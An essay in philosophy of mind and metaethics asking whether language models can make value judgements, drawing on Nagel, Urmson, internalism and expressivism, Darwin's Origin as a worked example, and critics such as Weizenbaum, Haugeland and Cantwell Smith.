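# Can an AI system make value judgements, and does it matter that nothing is at stake for it?

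## What a value judgement is, and what it means to ask an AI for one

A value judgement is a claim that something is good, bad, better, important or worth doing. Philosophers contrast it with a claim about how things are. "The bridge is 200 metres long" is a claim of fact, while "the bridge is ugly" and "the city was wrong to build it" are value judgements. Reviewers, examiners and prize juries make such judgements as part of their work. In the 2020s people also began to ask AI systems for them, chiefly language models. Developers train these programs to continue text, and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly. A student might ask which of two essays is better, a researcher which of forty papers matter, and a reader what the most important idea in a book is. The system usually answers fluently and gives reasons.

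People disagree about how to regard such an answer. As far as anyone has shown, a language model loses nothing when its verdict is wrong, and it has never needed or loved the thing it ranks. Some conclude that its answer is not a judgement. Others accept it as a judgement but distrust it, and still others think a judge without interests is exactly what we should want. They disagree partly because they use "value judgement" to mean different things.

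Moral, aesthetic and importance judgements rest on different grounds. A moral judgement ("the editor was wrong to print the letter without permission") is about how people ought to act, and the person making it normally expects it to apply to anyone in the same position. An aesthetic judgement ("the second essay is more graceful") is about how a thing strikes someone who pays attention to it, and many people think you have to have read the essay yourself to make it. A judgement of importance ("the plague was the most important event of the fourteenth century in Europe") is about how much depends on a thing or how much attention it deserves. You can judge something important without approving of it or enjoying it, and an idea can be important even if it is false or harmful.

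### Characterising and appraising

Ernest Nagel drew the most useful distinction for requests of this kind in *The Structure of Science* (1961), where he asked whether sociologists and anthropologists could keep their own values out of their findings. Some critics held that these researchers could not even describe their subject without evaluating it. Leo Strauss, whom Nagel quotes, thought a description of concentration camps that avoided the word "cruelty" would be a bitter satire. Nagel replied that the critics had confused two senses of "value judgement".

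Nagel's example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than is normal for its species, and so is less able to keep its temperature constant. To call a particular animal anaemic, a physiologist has to weigh evidence against a somewhat vague standard, since the normal count varies from animal to animal and with age and altitude. The physiologist may even treat anaemia as a matter of degree. Nagel calls the conclusion a characterising judgement, an estimate of how far something meets a recognised standard. If the physiologist adds that anaemia is undesirable, and deplores this animal's having it, she makes an appraising judgement, which expresses approval or disapproval. She can judge that the animal is anaemic without having a view on whether that is a pity, but she can't consistently deplore its anaemia without holding that it is anaemic.

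Nagel acknowledged that ordinary language does not keep characterising and appraising apart. Sociologists who call an attitude "mercenary" usually disapprove of it, and he pointed out that a physicist who calls a pump inefficient usually disapproves of it too. People also tend to overlook appraisals that they share. He claimed only that we can separate the two in principle, even if it is difficult in practice. He also accepted that a sociologist might characterise a community from a "total impression" and be unable to state the exact grounds. Requiring a language model to state every ground for a ranking therefore sets a stricter standard than Nagel set for sociologists.

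Much of what people want from AI systems requires only a characterising judgement. A teacher can supply a marking scheme and ask which of two essays meets it better without asking the system to care about good essays. But Nagel's account applies only where there is a type or standard that people commonly recognise and can more or less define. There is such a standard for anaemia, but for "important contribution" there is none, or at least no single one.

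### Grading by accepted criteria

Urmson (1950), in *On Grading*, suggested that to call something good is to grade it against standards, much as a packer grades apples. The philosopher Brand Blanshard describes and attacks this proposal in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* (emotivism is the theory that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false). A packer labels an apple "super" for its size, ripeness and colour. The word "good" has the same meaning for apples, guns, cricketers and people, but the criteria for applying it differ. When two people share the criteria, facts can settle their dispute. Someone who thinks Jones a bad man may change his mind on learning that Jones pays his debts and is kind to his children.

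Apple grading shows how far this can go. The United States standards, published online in the eCFR, specify how much colour an apple of each listed variety must have to make a grade. For solid red varieties, the requirement is a percentage of the surface. Unlisted varieties have no colour requirement. An optical sorting machine can apply most of this, and nobody worries about whether the machine has preferences of its own. But the criterion asks for "a good shade of solid red", so people had to decide that colour should affect the grade and then which shades count as good.

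Disagreements about value are harder to settle when people differ over the criteria themselves. Blanshard imagines a communist and a democrat who disagree about whether Jones is a good man. Urmson saw that they cannot settle the matter by grading their criteria morally, since the moral criteria are what they dispute. He appealed instead to the word "enlightened". He thought almost any sober person would call a moral code more enlightened if the people who live under it enjoy more health, wealth and happiness. But he also held that calling something good is a choice that commits the grader to similar choices later. Blanshard thought these two claims were hard to hold together. He argued that if calling something good is a choice rather than a judgement, then picking the criteria seems to be a choice too, and reasons cannot support either one. If picking the criteria is a judgement that one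 can argue for, there is no reason to deny that "this is good" is also a judgement. He conceded that he might have misread Urmson's brief outline.

The dispute matters for machines because people already delegate the work of applying criteria, to clerks as well as to sorters. Doubts about AI mostly concern choosing the criteria and standing behind them. A question about a famous book shows how a few ordinary words can call for much of that work without making it obvious.

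### The most important contribution of *On the Origin of Species*

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made at least three contributions that could reasonably be called its most important. Many people would choose natural selection, the mechanism Darwin proposed for much of evolutionary change: individuals vary, some variations help them survive and breed, offspring inherit those variations, and over many generations the population changes. Another is common descent, the thesis that living species descend from one or a few ancestors, so that their relationships form a branching tree. The third is the hundreds of pages of evidence that evolution had happened at all, drawn from pigeon breeding, fossils, island species, embryos and useless organs.

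In *Good and Evil*, Peter Geach observed that a big flea is not a big animal, because the meaning of "big" depends on the noun it describes. He argued that "good" always works this way. "Important" seems to work similarly, but "contribution" does little to fix its meaning, because it doesn't specify what the thing contributes to. There is reason not to choose a "most important contribution" too quickly, since the phrase leaves open to whom it is important, by what standard, compared with which alternatives, and as judged at what date.

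The standard does the most to change the answer.

| Standard | Strongest candidate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading naturalists at the time | The assembled evidence | Lamarck and others had already proposed that species change, and had convinced few naturalists |
| Explaining what nobody had explained | Natural selection | It accounts for the fit of eyes and wings to their uses without a designer |
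| Organising later research | Common descent | Biologists who classify species, place fossils or compare DNA rely on a shared tree |
| Changing how people saw themselves | Common descent | It implied that humans have animal ancestors, although Darwin barely mentioned humans in the book |
| Being new in print | Open to dispute | Papers by Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had announced natural selection in 1858 |

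Each row is a characterising judgement in Nagel's sense. Readers could accept all of them and disagree only about which standard ought to count.

The answer also depends on the other open terms. A microbiologist who studies drug resistance works with natural selection every day, while a museum taxonomist relies on common descent and may go weeks without thinking about selection. The date matters because most naturalists accepted evolution within a couple of decades of 1859, but many doubted that natural selection could explain as much as Darwin claimed. Those doubts were still strong in 1900, so a well-informed judge that year could have had good grounds for choosing common descent. Natural selection gained its present place in the textbooks after the 1930s and 1940s, when biologists combined it with Mendel's genetics. Less obviously, the answer depends on the alternatives being compared.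 If only ideas count, the assembled evidence is excluded. If the comparison is with a world in which Darwin never wrote the book, the case for natural selection is weaker, since Wallace had reached the idea independently and would presumably have gone on arguing for it.

One may object that some things are just important, whoever is asking. Bernard Williams took this thought seriously in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, where he distinguished what is important to somebody from what is simply important. Completing his stamp collection with a certain stamp may matter enormously to Henry, but even Henry may see that the stamp is not important in the second sense. Williams was clearer about what this second sense excludes than about what it includes. It does not mean important to the universe, because in that sense nothing is important, nor does it mean that most people find the thing important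 or ought to. He doubted that anyone could give an account of it that was beyond dispute, because what people find important affects the explanations they offer. He also noted that there are different kinds of importance, such as moral and aesthetic, and that someone can always ask which kind is more important.

A person who asks about Darwin can fill in the four open terms and get a question with a defensible answer, or she can insist on the unqualified question. If Williams is right, an answer to the unqualified question draws on what the answerer finds important. It is far from obvious that a language model finds anything important, so it may have to rely on what others find important.

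### Report, application and verdict

A speaker who says "the most important contribution of the *Origin* is natural selection" could be doing one of three things. She may be reporting that biologists and historians commonly put natural selection first, which is a factual claim about opinion that a survey could refute. She may be applying a stated standard, such as explanatory power, whether or not she thinks it is the right one. Or she may be giving her own verdict, in which case she both applies a standard and endorses it.

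The wording of a sentence rarely shows whether the speaker is making a judgement or reporting one. A biology teacher who says the sentence in class may be repeating the textbook, and only further questions would show whether she has a view of her own. With language models, the grammar can also mislead readers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives ChatGPT the role of an agent, which may lead readers to imagine a speaker with intentions. They recommend separating descriptions of what a system observably does from claims about its underlying capacities. When a model outputs "I would choose natural selection", the sentence has the form of a verdict but may still be a report.

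Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, describes how easily people replace a value judgement with a question about what people think. "Is *Oppenheimer* a great film?" is hard to test, so they ask the different, easily tested question of whether most moviegoers reported thinking it great. Likewise, having features that people associate with beauty is not the same as being beautiful. An AI system can become very good at predicting people's answers, and Prewitt fears that people will then defer to the predictions and their own answers will gradually move towards them, so that the system appears to improve when it has not. He concludes that attempts to measure how good AI is at value judgements will never yield anything worth taking seriously. That conclusion is too strong where people have agreed on a standard, because an examiner can check whether an essay meets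 a marking scheme. His argument is stronger for verdicts in the full sense, because any test of those has to use somebody's verdict as the answer key.

A new book that nobody has reviewed helps distinguish reporting a judgement from making one. Suppose a reader gives a model the full text of a first monograph on medieval salt taxes and asks for the book's most important contribution. The model can't repeat received opinion of the book, as it could with Darwin, because none exists. It could still repeat what the author says the book contributes, usually in the introduction, but that would be a report from the least impartial source available. To do more than report, the model has to apply a standard to the text or give a verdict on it.

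Human experts also find this hard. The *Origin* was unreviewed at first too. Its central mechanism, natural selection, had drawn little response when members of the Linnean Society of London heard Darwin's and Wallace's papers on it in July 1858. The following spring the society's president, Thomas Bell, remarked that the past year had brought no discovery of the kind that revolutionises a science.

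### How a language model comes to give evaluative answers

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, including reviews, textbooks, prize citations and online arguments about books. The model predicts the next word or word fragment of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments. Writers on Darwin have praised natural selection so often that a model that has learned to continue text well will tend to complete "Darwin's greatest idea was" with "natural selection". At this stage, it will also produce a creationist's dismissal of Darwin if the preceding text reads like a creationist pamphlet.

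Further training turns the language model into something that answers questions. People write sample answers for the model to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer. The developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In some systems another language model does part of the rating, following principles the developer has written. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. No comparable check exists for the question about Darwin, so training there depends much more on what raters like.

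A rater who picks the better of two answers is making a value judgement, and may prefer an answer that is not the best supported one. Thousands of these choices shape whether a model commits to a judgement or hedges, which reasons it gives first, and how it treats the user's opinion.

A model that applies a given standard to the salt-tax monograph produces an answer that no training text contained. People, too, learn to evaluate from what they read and from the approval of others. So it is too quick to infer that a model can only report judgements. Nagel faced a related argument, that the social origin of claims about human affairs bears on their validity. He replied that two labourers can in general dig a ditch faster than one, and that he saw no reason why the truth of this should depend on who affirms it. But his example is a factual claim, and someone who wants a verdict on a book may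 care who gives it.

### Stakes, lived concern and a will of one's own

People who distrust a model's verdicts tend to say that it has no skin in the game, that it doesn't really care, or that it tells users what they want to hear. Each complaint is that the model lacks something different, although the three sound alike.

Stakes are what a judge could gain or lose from the verdict, or from its being wrong. A reviewer who praises a bad book loses some of her readers' trust. A judge's stakes are different from the harm a mistake would do to everyone else. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad an error would be. A scientist needs high confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because an error would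 harm patients, whatever happens to the scientist. A user can tell a model how bad an error would be for patients and ask it to require more evidence, but this does not give the model anything to lose. Human judges sometimes have little to lose either. Nagel mentions a theoretical physicist choosing between two statistical hypotheses about energy exchanges in atoms, who may have no special values at stake beyond a commitment to honest work.

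Lived concern is caring about something because you have lived with it, felt it or needed it. People can have lived concern without stakes, or stakes without lived concern. A retired teacher may care a great deal about how schools teach reading but gain nothing from any answer, while a bookmaker may have money on a match that bores him. Williams thought that if someone finds a thing important, it will affect that person's life in some way, though perhaps not by entering directly into any decision. One way to question whether a language model has lived concern is to ask whether it has a life that anything could affect.

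A will of one's own is the capacity to form commitments and keep them when others press for something else. A critic who changes her answer from common descent to natural selection because her editor frowned, without hearing a new argument, has shown little of it. This capacity does not seem to require feeling. Freire and colleagues report that psychologists who study how people attribute minds often separate agency (planning, self-control, communication) from experience (feeling, pain, pleasure), and that granting a system agency does not automatically mean granting it experience. Lived concern falls under experience and a will of one's own under agency, so evidence about one settles little about the other.

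### Whether it is a judgement, and whether it is a good one

Each lack could mean either that a model's answer is not a judgement or that it is a poor one.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to make a value judgement. According to an influential family of mid-twentieth-century theories, which the philosopher Paul Franco connects with Nagel's defence of value-neutral science, value judgements express emotions, commend or condemn, or issue commands, and do not describe the world. If expressing an emotion is essential, a system without emotions can only produce the words. (Nagel's distinction seems safe even if those theories are wrong, since the anaemia example requires only that one can apply a standard without approving of anything.) John Dewey took the opposite view. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, reports his view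 that value judgements do not differ in method from other scientific judgements. On that view, anything that can inquire well could make them. Motivational internalism sets a stricter condition, since it holds that anyone who sincerely makes an evaluative judgement is thereby motivated at least a little to act on it.

The quality of an answer depends on whether it fits the standard, stays the same when the question is reworded, and agrees with qualified people about as well as they agree with one another. This is separate from whether the answer is a judgement. An exhausted examiner who marks down the better essay has made a judgement, though a bad one. A slip of paper drawn from a hat may read "natural selection" and be right by several standards, although nobody has judged anything. So close agreement between models and experts would not prove that models judge, and models' rankings could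 be reliable even if models feel nothing. A researcher who only needs to know which paper to open first can use a sound ranking from a system that makes no judgements. The person who wrote the salt-tax monograph, and wants to know whether it was worth writing, may be asking for more than a sound ranking.

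## Whether a verdict without motivation counts as a judgement

Some people doubt that a system that wants nothing can judge the salt-tax monograph at all, even if its ranking is sound.

1. Whoever sincerely judges that something is good is motivated by that judgement, at least a little.
2. A language model has no motivation.
3. So a language model never sincerely judges that anything is good.

The conclusion follows from the premises. It does not cover characterising judgements, since a physiologist can judge that an animal is anaemic without wanting anything for it. It could be true even if the model gave the right answer every time. But if it is true, no model has ever appraised a book, even when its verdict reads like an appraisal.

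### Why judging might require being moved

The first premise is motivational internalism, which philosophers mostly discuss for moral judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), internalists now allow that a stronger desire may override the motivation that comes with a moral judgement, and that depression or weakness of will may defeat it. Externalists hold that a moral judgement moves people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right, though nearly everyone may have one.

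Internalists point out that people's motives reliably change when their moral judgements do. Suppose Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We expect Jones to stop protesting. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that externalists can explain this only by attributing to the good person a standing desire to do whatever is right. He objected that such a person would care about her friends' welfare only because it was right to do so, which he called a fetish.

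Internalism is hard to combine with two other plausible claims. Smith lists all three in *The Refined Moral Problem* (2023): people's judgements about what it is right for them to do express beliefs about an objective matter of fact; other things being equal, people who make these judgements are motivated accordingly (internalism); and motivation requires both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. If moral judgements always motivate people and beliefs alone never do, then moral judgements are not beliefs.

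Expressivists accept that result. A. J. Ayer thought that calling an action wrong expresses disapproval and adds no factual claim. Simon Blackburn agreed that ethical talk expresses attitudes, but tried to show that we can still legitimately speak of moral truth and error. Allan Gibbard, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), compared normative judgements to plans, including plans for situations the planner will never face, such as being Caesar at the Rubicon. On all three theories, a judgement requires someone who has the attitude or plan.

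*Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, a 2026 workshop paper by Dogkas, applies expressivism to language models. Dogkas holds that a model has no moral beliefs and tracks no moral truths. In his view, when it calls a situation unjust, it expresses a statistical average of the attitudes in its training text, none of which is its own. This is an odd sort of expressivism, because Ayer held that speakers express their own attitudes. The model's verdict, as Dogkas describes it, seems closer to a report of what other people feel. "Average" is also doubtful, since the same model can imitate a creationist pamphlet, and raters' preferences shape its later answers.

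### The amoralist and the blind user of colour words

An amoralist is someone who seems to make moral judgements competently but does not care about them at all. If such a person is possible, internalism is false, and a model's lack of motivation would not prevent it from judging. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists offer everyday examples, including psychopaths and people with depression.

R. M. Hare had given internalists a reply by identifying what he called an inverted-commas use of moral words. An unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence, for example, may tell the court that what he did was "wrong" and mean only that it is the sort of thing people call wrong. Lenman (1999) says in *The Externalist and the Amoralist* that such a speaker is in effect making a sociological claim. Much of what language models output about Darwin fits this description, because so many people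 have already ranked his ideas in print.

Smith also compared the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who wears a device that lets her apply colour words as reliably as sighted people do. Philosophers would disagree about whether she has mastered those words, because some think that mastering "red" partly consists in being able to have the right visual experiences. Smith argued that her reliability cannot settle the dispute, since both sides accept it. Likewise, he thought, an amoralist's correct use of "right" and "wrong" does not show that he has mastered moral terms.

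The comparison with the blind woman undermines any quick inference from a model's agreement with critics to its having made a judgement. It does less to show that the model has made none, because people tie colour words to experience for reasons that have nothing to do with amoralists, whereas externalists dispute the tie between value words and motivation. The comparison also fits some requests better than others. The woman's device responds to the coloured surfaces themselves, while a model that ranks paintings from reviews is more like someone who is told the colours by other people. With the salt-tax monograph, the model has the object itself, because the object is a text.

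David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), complained that Hare's reply does not take the amoralist seriously enough. We can conceive of someone who recognises that an act really is wrong and still asks why he should care. Brink attributes the connection between moral judgement and motivation to human psychology. If sympathy runs deep in human nature, moral motivation will be widespread and predictable without being necessary.

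Lenman answers that Brink begs the question, since the amoralist is conceivable only if externalism is true. He then imagines a planet called Amorality, where scientists detect moral facts much better than we do and write them down, but the facts make no difference to what the scientists want or do. He finds the story preposterous, and asks why it would be if externalism were right. He concludes that an amoralist makes sense only among people who care about morality. If everybody used "good" to mean whatever other people consider good, those other people would mean the same, and so on without end.

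Lenman makes a similar point about food. Suppose the inhabitants of Amorality never eat, and out of curiosity they study a property that turns out to belong to exactly the foods we find delicious. In his view, they have not been studying deliciousness, because they don't have that concept. Someone who agrees with him may think that a model has likewise learned which books people find important without judging any book important. But unlike the inhabitants of Amorality, the model learned from people who used the word "important" and cared about what they applied it to.

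Some internalists would think that difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an aid worker who, after twenty years of helping the poor, no longer feels any motivation to continue, though she still judges that she ought to. Philosophers have proposed that a judgement like hers can still count if it is suitably connected to judgements that do motivate, such as her own earlier ones. Jon Tresan considers a communal version, in which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. A model that had such a belief might then qualify because beliefs with the same content motivate the people around it. The model uses their words and responds to their corrections, but it is unclear whether it belongs to their community, because nobody has yet said what else membership would require.

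Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defended externalism without relying on shared intuitions about amoralists. Wallace (2001) describes her imagined case of Patrick, who is adept at moral thinking but shows no tendency to care whether he lives up to his conclusions. She looks for an explanation of Patrick's behaviour, and one candidate is that he sincerely makes moral judgements but is not moved by them. Internalists rule this out in advance, and she argues that anyone who rules out an otherwise eligible explanation must give a reason. The available reasons seem to presuppose internalism. Replying to critics, Svavarsdóttir (2001) wrote that her main aim was to undermine the use of internalism as a constraint on theories of moral judgement. She also answered the charge of fetishism by arguing that a good person can both want to be moral and care directly about her friends, and that a concern that began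 with the desire to be moral may later become independent of it.

Her argument about the burden of proof also counts against dismissing a model's verdict solely because no motive lies behind it. But it gives no positive reason to think that the model judges. We take for granted that Patrick understands what he is saying, whereas a model may instead be reproducing the patterns of other people's judgements, and we cannot rule that out so easily.

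There may be actual people like Patrick. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are counterexamples to internalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she reported that they reason about moral questions at a normal level but often fail to act accordingly, and that they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli. Critics replied that the patients lack moral concepts, or use moral words in inverted commas, or are motivated after all. Even if Roskies is right, her patients are a limited guide to machines. Their condition is called acquired sociopathy because it follows an injury, so many of them presumably learned moral words while they still cared, whereas a model has had no such earlier period.

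Internalists have also weakened their own thesis. Smith claimed only that a moral judgement motivates people who are practically rational, so an unmoved model might be an irrational judge rather than no judge at all. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith revises part of the theory behind this claim, rejecting an earlier account of what makes basic desires open to rational criticism. Wallace goes further. He accepts that Patrick may sincerely judge that he is obliged to help strangers, and suggests that Patrick does not regard the obligation as a reason to act. On this account, rational people are moved by the judgement that something counts in favour of acting.

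So the most plausible versions of the first premise are too weak to support the conclusion. Strict internalism is strong enough, but few people who are not already internalists have found it convincing.

### What realists and constructivists would want from such a judge

Cognitivists hold that value judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false, and realists add that some of them are true. For a realist who is also an externalist, such as Brink, something that wants nothing can still make value judgements. It has to discover the facts about what is good, and having no desires might even help. The remaining question is whether a language model can discover such facts.

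Dogkas argues that tracking moral properties is metaphysically impossible for a model because it only manipulates symbols. He draws on the realist Richard Boyd's idea that moral facts must causally regulate a judge's beliefs. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered the representation, the model's moves changed. So a system trained on sequences of symbols can come to track what the symbols are about. Freire and colleagues warn that a network may not robustly use all the information researchers can read out of it. A board position is also much easier to check than whether a book is good.

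Sharon Street's constructivism is less favourable to a judge without motivation. In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), she argued that nothing is valuable apart from creatures who value things. On her view, something is a reason for a person if it follows from the person's other values and the facts, by standards that are part of what valuing is. A judge that wants nothing has no values for anything to follow from, so it would have no reasons, and nothing would be important from its own point of view.

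An AI system could still work out what follows from somebody else's values. For example, a historian might care mainly about how poor households lived. The system might show her that, given her own commitments, a monograph's tables of household salt purchases matter more than its thesis about royal finance, which she might not have noticed. On Street's view, this claim about her values and the book could be true, but the historian would be the one to appraise the book.

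### What would count as motivation in a trained system

If motivation means felt desire, it seems obvious that language models have none. But internalists generally use a less demanding notion. For Lenman, a desire is any state whose aim is that the world should match its content, whereas a belief aims to match the world. A coding system that keeps revising a program until it passes its tests behaves as though it were in such a state. So does a thermostat, which suggests that the notion is too broad to distinguish systems that make judgements from simple devices that don't.

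A trained system does not necessarily want its reward. The reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, and it is normally absent when a user asks a question. Training can shape a system without making it seek what shaped it. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but the animals mostly want food, warmth and mates.

Researchers can instead look for motivation in behaviour, so the second premise can be investigated. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to report how motivated they are by a task, compares the reports with what the models go on to do, and tests whether encouraging or demotivating messages have an effect. But internalists need motivation that depends on the verdict, and a model might work harder after encouragement whichever essay it had ranked first. A better test would be to change the model's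 verdict by argument and see whether its later choices change too, as Jones's did.

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of what language models can do, separates moral judgement from moral motivation. It defines judgement as the ability to map a situation to an appropriate moral label, and motivation as consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs across contexts. Anyone who scores the two separately accepts that a model could do well on judgement and badly on motivation, which a strict internalist would deny. Consistency is also weaker than what internalists mean by motivation, since a printed rule book is consistent but has no motivation.

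In the essay *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks argues that moral judgement requires more than motivation. He thinks that making a moral judgement means stepping back from one's inclinations and asking whether acting on them would be good, where the answer affects what one does. He calls this separation from one's inclinations reflective distance. A chess program can pursue a win relentlessly without any reflective distance. In chess, "good" can simply mean "likely to help you win", so there is no further question about whether a move is good.

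Sparks then looks for reflective distance in several designs. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward. If its designers fix the reward, it can learn which actions earn more but cannot evaluate whether the reward is worth earning. A system trained to predict human moral verdicts does not step back from its own motives either, and it would preserve the opinions of imperfect people at one place and time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. Sparks objects that such a machine could eventually become certain of these preferences, and that it should still be able to judge whether satisfying them is right. Majorities have at times preferred to keep people in subservient roles because of their race or sex.

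The closest thing Sparks finds to a moral judgement is a value function, the part of some systems that predicts future reward. It resembles a belief, because it can be mistaken, and a desire, because it guides action. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, mentions a solution to Smith's puzzle that treats moral judgements as a third kind of attitude, with features of both belief and desire. But Sparks concludes that a value function does not let a system examine its motives and decide which to endorse. Still, he sees no reason to think that machines capable of moral judgement are impossible.

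Sparks's essay considers reinforcement learning in general, and language models complicate its argument. A language model asked whether a marking scheme rewards the right things can easily produce a searching criticism, even of the scheme it is supposed to apply. But Sparks requires that the answer affect what the system does. Human examiners do not always meet this condition, since many of them think a scheme is silly and apply it anyway because it is their job. Sparks also admits that he does not know what brings reflection to an end. People usually stop at values they got from their upbringing, so the fact that a model's values came from training cannot be a decisive objection to it.

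"Moral machine" can mean several things. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence, the capacity to identify and weigh morally relevant considerations and reach judgements that suit the context, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. Moral patiency concerns whether an entity can be harmed or otherwise deserves moral consideration. A system that could not suffer might still be competent. Freire and colleagues think that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation and concern for others. They leave open how well models handle morally relevant information, and cite Haas and colleagues for two reasons this is difficult to assess. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a problem or reproducing patterns from its training data, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. The second point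 is also a difficulty for the view that models make value judgements, because endorsing a standard seems to require a settled point of view.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that older tests for artificial moral agents assumed a design that people could inspect. Because these systems are opaque, he proposes ten functional criteria instead, among them moral concordance and sensitivity to context. A system could meet criteria like these, and that may be enough for deciding where to use it, but it wouldn't settle whether a verdict without motivation counts as a judgement.

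### Whether the argument reaches judgements of importance

Internalism applies most naturally to judgements such as "I ought to repay the money". Zangwill (2006) attacks the view in *The indifference argument*, and assumes from the start that the dispute is about moral judgements concerning one's own present or future actions. The judgement "Natural selection is the most important contribution of the *Origin*" is neither moral nor about what the speaker should do. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* states internalism more broadly, as the view that anyone who makes a genuine normative judgement is motivated to act accordingly. But it isn't clear what acting accordingly would be when someone ranks the ideas in the *Origin*.

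If calling natural selection "important" means that a great deal depended on it, the judgement calls for no action. A historian can reach it without wanting anything, so the argument that judgement requires motivation does not apply. If it means that natural selection deserves the most attention, the judgement recommends actions such as teaching the idea early, giving it more pages, or objecting when an editor wants to cut it. Motivation can be indirect in this way. Lenman points out that someone who thinks swearing wrong might refrain from it, bring up her children not to swear, or vote for a party that opposes it. If a biologist called common descent the idea most worth students' attention but felt no inclination to include it in any course, we would wonder whether she was only repeating what others say.

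So internalism can apply to a ranking of Darwin's contributions, but only if the ranking is also a claim about what deserves attention. A model that answers one question in a chat has little opportunity to act on such a claim, while a system that decides which chapters to read closely and how much space to give each in a report has more.

The table compares the main views using two example answers. The characterising answer is "by explanatory power, natural selection comes first", and the appraising answer is "natural selection deserves the most attention". The comparison depends on the assumption that a model can represent a standard at all, which some of the cognitive scientists Freire and colleagues discuss would deny.

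| View | Characterising answer | Appraising answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict internalism | A judgement, with no motive needed | A judgement only if it moves the model; otherwise at most a report |
| Smith's internalism | A judgement | If the model is unmoved, it is irrational or has not judged |
| Communal internalism | A judgement | Possibly a judgement, if the model belongs to a community that such beliefs move |
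| Expressivism | A belief about how well the idea meets a standard | A judgement only if the model has the attitude or plan itself |
| Externalist realism | A judgement | A judgement if the model represents what is good, whatever it wants |
| Street's constructivism | Can be true, including about the reader's own values | Cannot be true from the model's standpoint if it values nothing |
| Sparks on reflective distance | Comparable to ranking chess moves | Requires a model that can question its own goals and act on the answer |

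## Whether a judge needs stakes and lived experience

A judge can want to reach the right verdict without having anything to lose or having lived through anything like the case. Several critics of AI think such a judge lacks something essential, but writers on taste, morals and law have often thought that a judge with something to lose should step aside.

### Computers that don't give a damn

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in 1966. The program imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was troubled that users believed it was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain things even if they can. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the central passages. Weizenbaum wrote that "judgment" is the wrong word for what a computer does, since its decision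 follows from logic alone and could have had only one outcome. He allowed that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise.

The point about a single outcome does not fit language models well, because they usually choose each word partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. This randomness does not make them judges, and Weizenbaum himself remarked that computers can flip coins. His objection to the basis of the decision holds up better. A record of accurate rankings would not answer it, since he had already conceded that the machine might be right.

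But Weizenbaum still needs to explain what is wrong with the basis on which a computer judges. According to Just Tech's online summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he thought computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, and he distinguished deciding, which people can program a computer to do, from choosing, which takes judgement and can draw on emotion. It makes sense to want compassion from a psychiatrist, but it is harder to see why a scholar looking for the most original of forty papers on salt taxes should want it from whoever sorts them.

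The best-known version of this complaint is the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. It appears in "Understanding Natural Language" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1979), reprinted in *Having Thought* (1998). He argued that to follow even a simple story, a reader often has to grasp what a character has to be ashamed or proud of, and that only a being that cares who it is can care about such things. If he was right, a language model cannot read the salt-tax monograph in the full sense, and so cannot judge it.

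Haugeland's argument applies more strongly to a memoir than to a table of salt prices. It is also somewhat weaker now that models can explain in detail why a character is ashamed. Haugeland could reply that they do so without understanding shame. But in 1979 he could also point to programs that failed to follow a simple story, and today's models can follow one.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in both philosophy and computer science, developed Haugeland's complaint into a theory in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He divides intelligence into reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is the way they represent it. Judgement is "dispassionate deliberative thought", grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and appropriate to the situation. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651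 that "reasoning is but reckoning", which Haugeland calls the earliest expression of the computational view of thought. Cantwell Smith thinks Hobbes left out judgement, the more important half.

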